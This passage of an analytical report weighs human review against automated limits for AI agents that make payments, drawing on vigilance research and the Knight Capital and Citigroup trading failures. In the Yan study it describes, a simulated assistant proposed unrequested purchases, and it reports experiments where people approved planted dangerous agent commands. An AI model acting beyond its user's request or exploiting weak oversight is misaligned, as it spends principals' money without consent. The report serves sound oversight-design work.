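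Actual machine payments are smaller still. The 136.7 million x402 settlements that Ling and colleagues examined were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. If every one had been wrong, a reviewer who caught 70 per cent would have saved 23 cents per review, less than the review costs. The average rises to 63 cents for settlements that reached a party outside any linked group of wallets. Even then, more than half the payments would have to be wrong for reviews to save more than they cost.

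But the break-even value applies to individual payments, and some can be large even when the average is low. Suppose 1 per cent of the firm's payments, or 10,000, average $100 and account for half the money. Fourteen people could review them for $2,500 a day and save about $7,000. This supports Davidovic and Tourpe's recommendation that people approve high-value or high-risk payments and leave the rest.

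The formula also leaves out harm beyond the payment itself. A thief may test stolen credentials with a $2 purchase before making thousands more, so catching the first one saves much more than $2. A small payment to a company under sanctions can bring a legal penalty, and customers may leave a firm whose agents pay fraudsters. If each wrong payment causes extra harm averaging *h*, a review is worthwhile when *p × d × (v + h)* exceeds *c*. For the firm's $2 payments, that requires an *h* of about $34, which would be the average if one in every thousand wrong payments did $34,000 of extra harm and the rest did none.

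This is the best economic argument for checking small payments, but it depends on reviewers noticing the dangerous ones. Someone who looks at a payee's name for a few seconds is unlikely to recognise a sanctioned company, whereas software can compare every name with a sanctions list. A reviewer can also spot a repeating fault and prevent later losses without having checked every earlier payment, so the argument supports checking some payments more than checking all of them.

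The calculation leaves out some factors, which makes review look cheaper than it is. If reviewers wrongly refused 1 per cent of the good payments, they would block 9,900 legitimate purchases a day, more than the 7,000 errors they caught. A firm also loses less than the full value of a wrong payment if it can get a refund or has overpaid by only a tenth, which raises the break-even value further.

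### How quickly the money leaves

People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a signal they are expecting. Reading an unfamiliar payment takes several seconds, and deciding whether it makes sense takes longer. The main payment methods leave very different amounts of time for this:

| Method | Time to accept or refuse | Time until the money has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Usually a few seconds | Commonly one to three business days, according to Jin and colleagues |
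| Euro instant transfer | Within ten seconds, at any hour, under EU law | The same ten seconds |
| Stablecoin payment over x402 | About a second for the whole exchange | Seconds, with no way for the payer to cancel |

A merchant can cancel a card charge before settlement, which leaves time to correct mistakes, but an instant transfer leaves none because the payee can spend the money straight away. Stablecoin transfers on Base can take many minutes to become practically irreversible, because Base publishes its records to another blockchain, Ethereum, which takes time to finalize them. The payer still can't withdraw the transfer during that time.

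Automated checks fit within all these times. Davidovic and Tourpe report that fraud-scoring systems from Visa and Mastercard assess a payment in milliseconds, and Wang aims for all of AESP's checks together to add a median delay of less than 200 milliseconds. The hypothetical firm's agents would make about 350 more payments in the 30 seconds a person needs to check one, if nothing delayed them.

Under live supervision, where payments don't wait for a person, the loss during the exposure window is:

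*loss = payments per second × average value × seconds until the payments stop*

At the firm's normal rate of 11.6 payments a second, ten minutes of faulty $2 payments cost about $13,900. If the fault also speeds the agents up 100-fold, the same ten minutes cost about $1.39 million, and the agents spend a normal day's total in under fifteen minutes. Even if a supervisor stopped them ten seconds after the fault began, the firm would lose about $23,000 at that faster rate. These figures assume that every payment in the period is faulty and that no spending cap or empty wallet stops the payments.

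A 100-fold jump would be obvious on a chart of payments per minute, but an agent that pays the wrong seller at its usual rate is much harder to notice. If that began at six on a Friday evening and nobody looked until nine on Monday morning, the firm would lose $5.25 million. The exposure window depends at least as much on how long people take to notice a fault as on how quickly they can stop the agent.

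Members of a consortium on AI in British finance were similarly concerned that AI agents may shorten decision times enough to strain escalation procedures and kill switches, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some asked whether this was new, given the long experience with algorithmic trading. Davidovic and Tourpe conclude that human approval alone is not enough when failures come quickly or in clusters.

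### Slowing payments down

Agents don't have to pay this quickly. A payment for a credit report doesn't need to go through within a second, and Munday lists as an open question whether payment systems should support more frequent, smaller payments at all. British law already treats delay as a safeguard. Since October 2024, a payment service provider with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay a payment for up to four business days. Perhaps firms should make their agents wait until people can keep up.

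This works well for large payments that aren't urgent. An invoice due in 30 days can wait until the afternoon. In Besanson's example, a purchasing agent's orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager's approval. If nobody answers, the system refuses the order, because approving it by default would make the check useless whenever managers were busy. Payments of this size can justify a check much longer than 30 seconds. At $30 an hour and with the same error and detection rates, an hour-long review breaks even on a payment of about $4,300.

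Davidovic and Tourpe warn, however, that waiting for human approval could make hedging less effective and increase liquidity risk, the risk of not having cash available when payments are due. They cite the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026). The published summary records that agentic AI challenges the idea of a human in the loop, but it doesn't mention liquidity, so the argument is better credited to their IMF note.

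*From prompts to payments* explains that banks in large-transfer systems constantly weigh the cost of holding cash against the cost of paying late. They also reuse incoming money to make their own payments, so one held transfer can leave the next bank short. Delays also create currency risk. If an agent orders euros to cover a bill and the order waits an hour for approval, the exchange rate could move against the firm in the meantime.

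Holding a payment for review usually costs little in interest. At 5 per cent a year, delaying $5 million costs about $29 for an hour and $685 overnight. The serious losses come from missing a deadline or triggering a default, so treasury payments need an approver who is available before the cut-off time.

Delaying payments doesn't reduce their number, and a million payments still need about 8,300 hours of review. For 70 reviewers to keep up, the firm would have to cut its payments by 95 per cent, to about 50,000 a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the milder approach of setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the work exceeds it, adding delay, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. This protects the quality of review, but the firm has to accept that some work will stop.

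Batching payments reduces the number of decisions. If the firm bought from 500 sellers and paid each one once a day, people would have to check 500 bills a day, averaging $4,000 each. At five minutes a bill, seven reviewers could check them all. Fees would fall as well. Jin and colleagues quote the payment company Stripe's standard American rate of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. At that rate, the fee on a $2 card payment is about 36 cents, which is more than the human review costs. The fee on a single $4,000 charge is about $116, compared with about $716 for 2,000 separate $2 charges.

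A person reviewing a daily bill sees a total and perhaps a pattern. That may be enough to spot a seller whose charges have tripled, but it won't reveal one wrong purchase among 2,000. Someone also has to extend credit, either the sellers by delivering before they are paid or the firm by depositing money with them in advance. If the sellers have already delivered, refusing to pay the bill doesn't undo the purchases, so an agent stuck in a loop could still leave the firm owing for 40,000 reports. To prevent that, the firm has to hold the orders for review as well as the payments.

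Holding orders is least practical when an agent buys things in the middle of a task. Suppose a research agent needs to make 20 purchases in sequence, each depending on the result of the last. The payments take about 20 seconds in total over x402. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds, with no queue, adds ten minutes, and holding each one for an hour adds 20 hours. Wang argues that having a person approve every such request defeats the purpose of delegating the task. Waiting can also mean missing an offer that expires, such as the last seat on a flight. A person could approve the research agent's whole task and budget in a single review, but software would then have to enforce the budget on each purchase.

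## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

The break-even calculation assumed that reviewers notice 70 per cent of wrong payments. That is about right for people looking for an error that occurs once in a hundred cases. People do much worse when errors are rarer, or when they have got used to approving whatever a machine proposes. Psychologists have studied these failures since the 1940s, and researchers have recently begun to test people who supervise AI agents.

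### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their patrols went on, despite their training and obvious motivation. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a laboratory version of the job built by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. Participants watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps. Some participants watched for two hours without a break, while others did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them.

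Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low, but the participants who rested recovered fully. Shalev calls the fall drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, puts it at about 10 per cent in the first half hour, with a slower decline afterwards. The chapter adds that in later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A fall of about 10 per cent would not rule out live supervision.

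Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. Tired observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or their attention may lapse. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to 1963, when two teams reached opposite conclusions. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies in which only reluctance to report and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline.

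People also detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the background events come faster, even if the share of signals stays the same. The hypothetical firm makes 11.6 payments a second, so a live supervisor would have to watch charts and alerts rather than individual payments. This could help, because people notice large, lasting signals more easily than brief, faint ones. A designer can make a chart turn red and stay red.

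Regular breaks require more staff. If supervisors alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work, each eight-hour shift includes four hours of watching. Staffing one screen around the clock then takes about nine people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. That is far fewer than the 1,940 people needed to approve every payment.

### When errors are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent of the images did, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Payment review resembles the 1 per cent condition, because people would soon stop using an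 agent that made half its payments wrongly.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates two causes of misses. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person can tell wrong items from good ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the person wants before calling an item wrong. If the evidence follows normal distributions of equal spread, then

*share of wrong payments caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)*

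*share of good payments wrongly stopped = Φ(−d′/2 − c)*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d′* = 3 and *c* = 0, a reviewer catches 93 per cent of wrong payments and wrongly stops 6.7 per cent of good ones. If *c* rises to 1, the reviewer catches 69 per cent and wrongly stops 0.6 per cent. These two cases come close to Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, although the reviewer's eyesight and knowledge have not changed.

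In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by 1.8 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.46 to 2.14. Their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. The shift in criterion was not reliably smaller for professional screeners and radiologists than for novices.

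The shift is partly sensible. If the hypothetical firm reviewed all its payments and 1 per cent were wrong, moving *c* from 0 to 1 would let through about 2,400 more wrong payments a day but prevent about 60,000 good ones from being refused. In the same model, a reviewer who aimed only to minimise mistakes would set *c* at ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*, where *p* is the share of payments that are wrong. That reviewer would catch about 49 per cent of wrong payments when 1 per cent are wrong, and 21 per cent when 0.1 per cent are. A firm that wants reviewers to catch more has to tell them that a missed error is worse than a needless refusal, and accept more refusals.

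A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors overall, which may make it harder to catch. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27 per cent of the items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. A payment reviewer might similarly learn to spot duplicate invoices, which turn up every day, but miss the rare case in which a thief has changed a supplier's bank details.

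The effect may be smaller at work. Small studies in Caruso and colleagues' sample reported larger shifts than big ones, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with usable data. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after each item whether they had been right, which payment reviewers rarely learn. In some realistic tasks, including one on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback.

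### Trusting the machine's answer

In the experiments on clocks and luggage, people judged the evidence for themselves. A payment reviewer also sees that an agent has already chosen the purchase, usually with a plausible reason attached. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, describes two kinds of mistakes: errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The review found both in experts and novices, and concluded that instructions do not prevent them. People also monitor automation less closely when they have other work at the same time.

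*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a controlled experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had no aid. The gauges showed both groups the same information, but when the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Software that highlights suspicious payments could similarly make reviewers more likely to miss the suspicious ones it leaves unmarked.

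*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, require that people can override them, or demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people often can't do what these policies expect, so the policies give false assurance and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He cites experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell how accurate the algorithm was.

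Predicting a stranger's behaviour is harder than checking an invoice against an order, so Green's pessimism about human judgement may not carry over fully to payments. People do better when they have information the machine lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers at an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had corrupted some risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they could also draw on the call itself. Green proposes that whoever relies on human oversight should first show by experiment that it works, and this seems right for payments in any case.

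### Approving what an AI agent asks

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from programming, where agents need permission to run commands on a developer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports the largest experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode, software that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

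People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop may arise because people who approve everything get through prompts faster and so are more likely to reach 50. The testers blocked only six commands that the software allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

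The result deserves some suspicion because Anthropic was promoting the software that did better. The testers worked in a test environment, where they couldn't lose projects of their own, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The announcement also omits how often the software blocked harmless commands in this experiment, so the comparison is one-sided. Still, even if real stakes tripled the detection rate of 13.6 per cent, more than half of the dangerous commands would get through.

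Anthropic's usage data are harder to interpret, because accurate and inaccurate reviewers can have the same approval rate. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, although it says most prompts are probably for safe commands. If 3 per cent of requests are bad, users who refuse exactly those approve 97 per cent. If 1 per cent are bad, users who catch 13.6 per cent of them and refuse 2.9 per cent of the good ones also approve 97 per cent. To tell these users apart, researchers need requests whose correct answer is already known, such as the planted commands in the experiment.

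The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They probably reject many of these because they want changes rather than because they have spotted a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read a plan more carefully than a command. For payments, this is a reason to ask a person to approve a task and its budget rather than each purchase.

Experienced users of Claude Code more often let the agent run without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often, according to an earlier Anthropic study of real sessions reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent of sessions among new users to over 40 per cent after 750 sessions, and the interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent.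 These users seem to be moving from the equivalent of approving each payment to supervising payments live. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting.

In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervision demanding even when the agent reduced their workload. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users grant fewer permissions after an agent makes mistakes. Presumably, an agent that rarely makes mistakes gets less scrutiny, so its occasional mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

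### An experiment that included purchases

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to payments. In it, 113 American participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Two of the seven were purchases: $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

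One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve every action | AI model refers some | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
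| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The group that had to approve each action spent about eight seconds on each decision and still allowed a third of the unrequested purchases. The group that set rules in advance did worst, mainly because participants seldom used the rules to decide anything. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", and most then approved the purchases when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The results therefore provide little evidence about companies that set strict limits and have software enforce them.

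Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including those who had blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. This fits Green's worry about false assurance, but here the overseers themselves felt assured.

The study has limits. Its author worked alone, without a formal ethics review, and assigned the last participants recruited only to the rules group. More importantly, participants were spending imaginary money, and some may have approved the insurance because they thought it was a good idea. The study counts that as an error because nobody had asked for insurance, but a real traveller might be glad to have it.

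### What improves detection

Rest is the best-supported remedy for the decline in detection during long watches. The evidence includes the half-hour break in Mackworth's experiment and another experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A telephone message partway through the watch also sharply improved detection, but warning participants that they were entering a danger period had no effect.

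When errors are rare, a firm can plant test cases among the real payments. Airport scanners do this by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, made observers more willing to report targets, and the effect lasted into the next period when targets were rare. Across studies, feedback on the ordinary stream had the opposite effect, increasing the shift towards missing targets by nearly one standard deviation. This is probably because someone who hears "correct, nothing wrong" hundreds of times learns to expect nothing wrong. Reviewers should therefore get prompt feedback on the planted payments rather than on every payment.

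Planted payments also measure how well the reviewers are doing. About 320 would be enough to estimate a true detection rate of 70 per cent to within five percentage points. The software must make sure that none of them is sent.

Another idea is to show people fewer payments, with a higher proportion of errors. Suppose 10,000 of the hypothetical firm's daily payments are wrong, and software that refers 50,000 payments to people catches 8,000 of those. Then 16 per cent of the payments reviewers see are wrong, and the research on rare targets suggests they should catch more of the errors. Yan's results cast some doubt on this. In the group with an AI model, seven of every ten prompts were for unrequested actions, and people still approved 46 per cent of those, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw everything. The participants had only a few minutes to notice the pattern, so reviewers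 who use such a filter every day might do better. Coping with the false alarms in real payment monitoring is a separate difficulty.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examined five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control those guardrails. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a system that predicts each user's permission decisions, with 94.4 per cent accuracy for its high-confidence predictions. Such a system would remove many routine prompts, but if it were trained on a careless user's approvals, it would reproduce that user's mistakes.

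A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 70 per cent of wrong payments, together they catch 91 per cent, at twice the cost. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets are almost random, so a second reviewer would catch many of them. People tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets, so a second reviewer would add less there. Reviewers may also be less careful if they know that a colleague is checking.

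Training can work if it gives people real practice. In an experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, participants practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then did not decline during a watch. This kind of training suits patterns that always look the same, such as a duplicate invoice number, but software can find these more cheaply. For judgements that change from case to case, clear explanations seem more promising. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when they made the answers easier to check. For payments, that suggests showing the original request beside the purchase rather than the agent's account of why it bought the item. *From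 Delegation to Action Approval* proposes that previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions, but this is untested.

### How far the results carry over to payments

The signals in Mackworth's clock test, a laboratory vigilance task, disappeared in a moment, whereas images in medical and baggage screening stay until the viewer moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Approving each payment is closer to screening, while live supervision is closer to the clock test. Live supervision is even more like the work of network-security analysts, who spend long periods sifting alerts that are mostly false.

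Payments are also easier to check than luggage in some respects, because a reviewer can look up the order, the budget and the seller's history. But unlike a knife in a bag, a mistaken purchase may look exactly like a good one. If the agent buys a $2 credit report on the wrong supplier, the price, seller and description will seem normal. A reviewer can see the error only if they know which supplier the firm was considering, and finding that out may take much longer than 30 seconds.

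None of these experiments had people oversee a long stream of payments with a realistic share of errors. Yan's came closest, but 39 per cent of its actions were unrequested, and only two of those were purchases. The detection rates are still useful for testing the earlier arithmetic. The table keeps the assumptions that a review costs $0.25 and that 1 per cent of payments are wrong, and changes only the share of errors that people catch.

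| Detection rate taken from | Share caught | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a tool in 1% of images | 70% | $36 |
| Unrequested actions, with approval of every action | 60% | $42 |
| Dangerous command among coding prompts | 13.6% | $184 |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $500 |

A reviewer in the hypothetical firm would reach 50 prompts within the first half hour. If payment reviewers tire as the coding testers seemed to, checking each payment by hand would be worthwhile only for purchases of several hundred dollars. A firm can find out which row applies to it by planting test payments in its own queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

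## What automated trading shows

The experiments put people in laboratories or test environments. Share trading provides evidence from real workplaces, where software moved billions of dollars while trained staff watched screens with their employer's money at stake. Regulators have documented two of the failures, Knight Capital's in 2012 and Citigroup's in 2022, almost minute by minute.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

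Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes a fault in SMARS that went back years. Knight had stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the router's servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once exchanges had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

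In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. The rest happened in one morning:

- From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them as they came in. Nobody acted on them.
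- At 9:30 the market opened. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges after they had already filled the customers' requests.
- Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources.
- Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

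In about 45 minutes, the fault at Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Speed only partly explains Knight's losses. Staff had almost an hour and a half between the first e-mail and the market opening, and someone could have disconnected the router at any time in the 45 minutes that followed. They knew early on that something was wrong but not what it was, and the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An exposure window therefore includes the time people take to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop it.

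The SEC also listed controls that Knight lacked. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit might have stopped the router within seconds. Knight's main risk screen relied entirely on people watching it. It raised no alerts, lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them.

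Knight already used the missing technique in another group, where software automatically shut down some trading strategies when their losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in similar ways. It paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

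### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains why the trader didn't see the mistake. A price feed was down, so the system substituted a price of −1. The value the trader checked therefore read −58,000,000, the number they expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't look at them.

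A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, counts 65 of them as "hard blocks", which a trader can't override. The rest were "soft blocks", which the trader could dismiss together with one click, and did. The order then passed through several more controls:

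| Control | Could the trader override it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock | No | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft limits, including $50 million for each stock and $100 million for the whole basket | Yes | The trader dismissed them all without scrolling |
| Final confirmation box showing a total of about $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
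| Checks in the trading system for missing data and closed markets | No | Stopped 7 orders worth about $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | No, but monitoring staff could release the orders | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| 284 alerts about orders above $25 million | These only informed monitoring staff | Nobody escalated them |

The alerts in the last row all appeared within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it was answering clients' questions about the falling market. Its staff called other desks and read newswires to find out who was selling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

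By then the trader had found the error. At 9:07 they opened a risk screen to check a colleague's booking and saw a large, fast-growing position in the wrong direction. After several attempts they cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after it started executing. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and would lose $48 million, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen just over 4 per cent. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

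### Warnings and enforced limits

Software blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94 per cent. The warnings that the trader could dismiss stopped nothing. One explanation is poor design. The pop-up mixed hard and soft blocks and hid most of the list, and the warning about the basket's total value didn't give the total, again because of missing data. The FCA thinks that well-designed pop-ups make traders pause and reflect. But the final confirmation box was short and did show the total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK". This looks much like the reflexive approval and automation bias that researchers see in experiments.

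Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion in 2022. Both regulators concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added one there eleven days after it happened.

Enforced limits can fail too, usually because someone has set them too high. The intended order averaged about $166,000 a stock, so a limit of $2 billion a stock was about 12,000 times the normal size. The new $4 billion limit would still allow an order almost 70 times larger than the trader wanted. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far from where it started. Citigroup had loosened the trigger from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. Limits like these catch gross mistakes, but people have to keep them up to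 date.

The trading algorithm's design also happened to limit the damage. It spread sales over the day to avoid moving prices, which acted as a kind of velocity limit. By the time of cancellation, it had sold only a small part of what it could have.

A payment agent can have either kind of control. For example, when the agent reaches its daily budget, a soft block might send the principal a message asking whether to continue, while a hard block would stop the wallet from signing anything more. An agent that can raise its own budget has no hard block, even if the budget is written into the software that runs the agent.

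### What the trading rules require

The US Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. As the SEC restates it in the Knight order, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders with a mistaken price or size, judged singly or over a short period;
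- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC found insufficient.

The EU's rules are more detailed. They are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. RTS 6 imposes duties at each stage:

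- **Before launch**, someone whom senior managers have designated must authorise each new algorithm that executes orders, and each substantial update to one. The firm must set limits on the number, price and value of its orders and on how many exchanges it trades on.
- **Before each order**, software must check limits on price, value and volume, and on the number of messages that the firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
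- **During trading**, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the activity in real time. The monitoring software must raise alerts within five seconds of the event.
- **In an emergency**, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. The rule calls this "kill functionality". The European Securities and Markets Authority adds in a published answer that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, according to ESMA.
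- **After trades**, the firm must continuously check its exposure to losses and reconcile its records with those of exchanges and brokers.
- **Every year**, the firm must assess and validate its systems, fix what it finds and test that they can handle twice the highest volumes of the past six months.

The cap on repeated executions is the closest match for the agent stuck in a loop. If the cap were 20 purchases of the $2 report, the firm would lose about $40 before a person had to look.

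Neither set of rules requires a person to approve each order. RTS 6 requires live supervision whenever a firm is sending orders, which makes it more explicit than Article 14 of the AI Act. The American rule puts more weight on automatic limits. Part of the SEC's case against Knight was that the firm breached the rule by relying on live supervision alone, with people watching a screen that couldn't stop orders.

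The rules require software to raise an alert within five seconds, but they require staff only to respond "in a timely manner" and take remedial action as soon as possible. The hypothetical firm's agents make about 58 payments worth $116 in five seconds, so the firm would lose little before even the slowest permitted alert. At Citigroup, 284 alerts appeared almost at once, and the loss came during the 14 minutes that followed.

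A firm still has these duties if a person must approve its orders before they go out. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) still counts such trading as algorithmic if a computer determined any of an order's parameters, apart from where to send it. By the same reasoning, a firm that made someone approve each of its agents' payments would still need limits and monitoring.

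RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This gives firms a way to send unusual orders that are legitimate. At Citigroup, the trader who made the mistake could dismiss the soft warnings about it, whereas an exception to a hard limit under RTS 6 needs somebody else's approval.

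### Recent guidance, and how well the rules work

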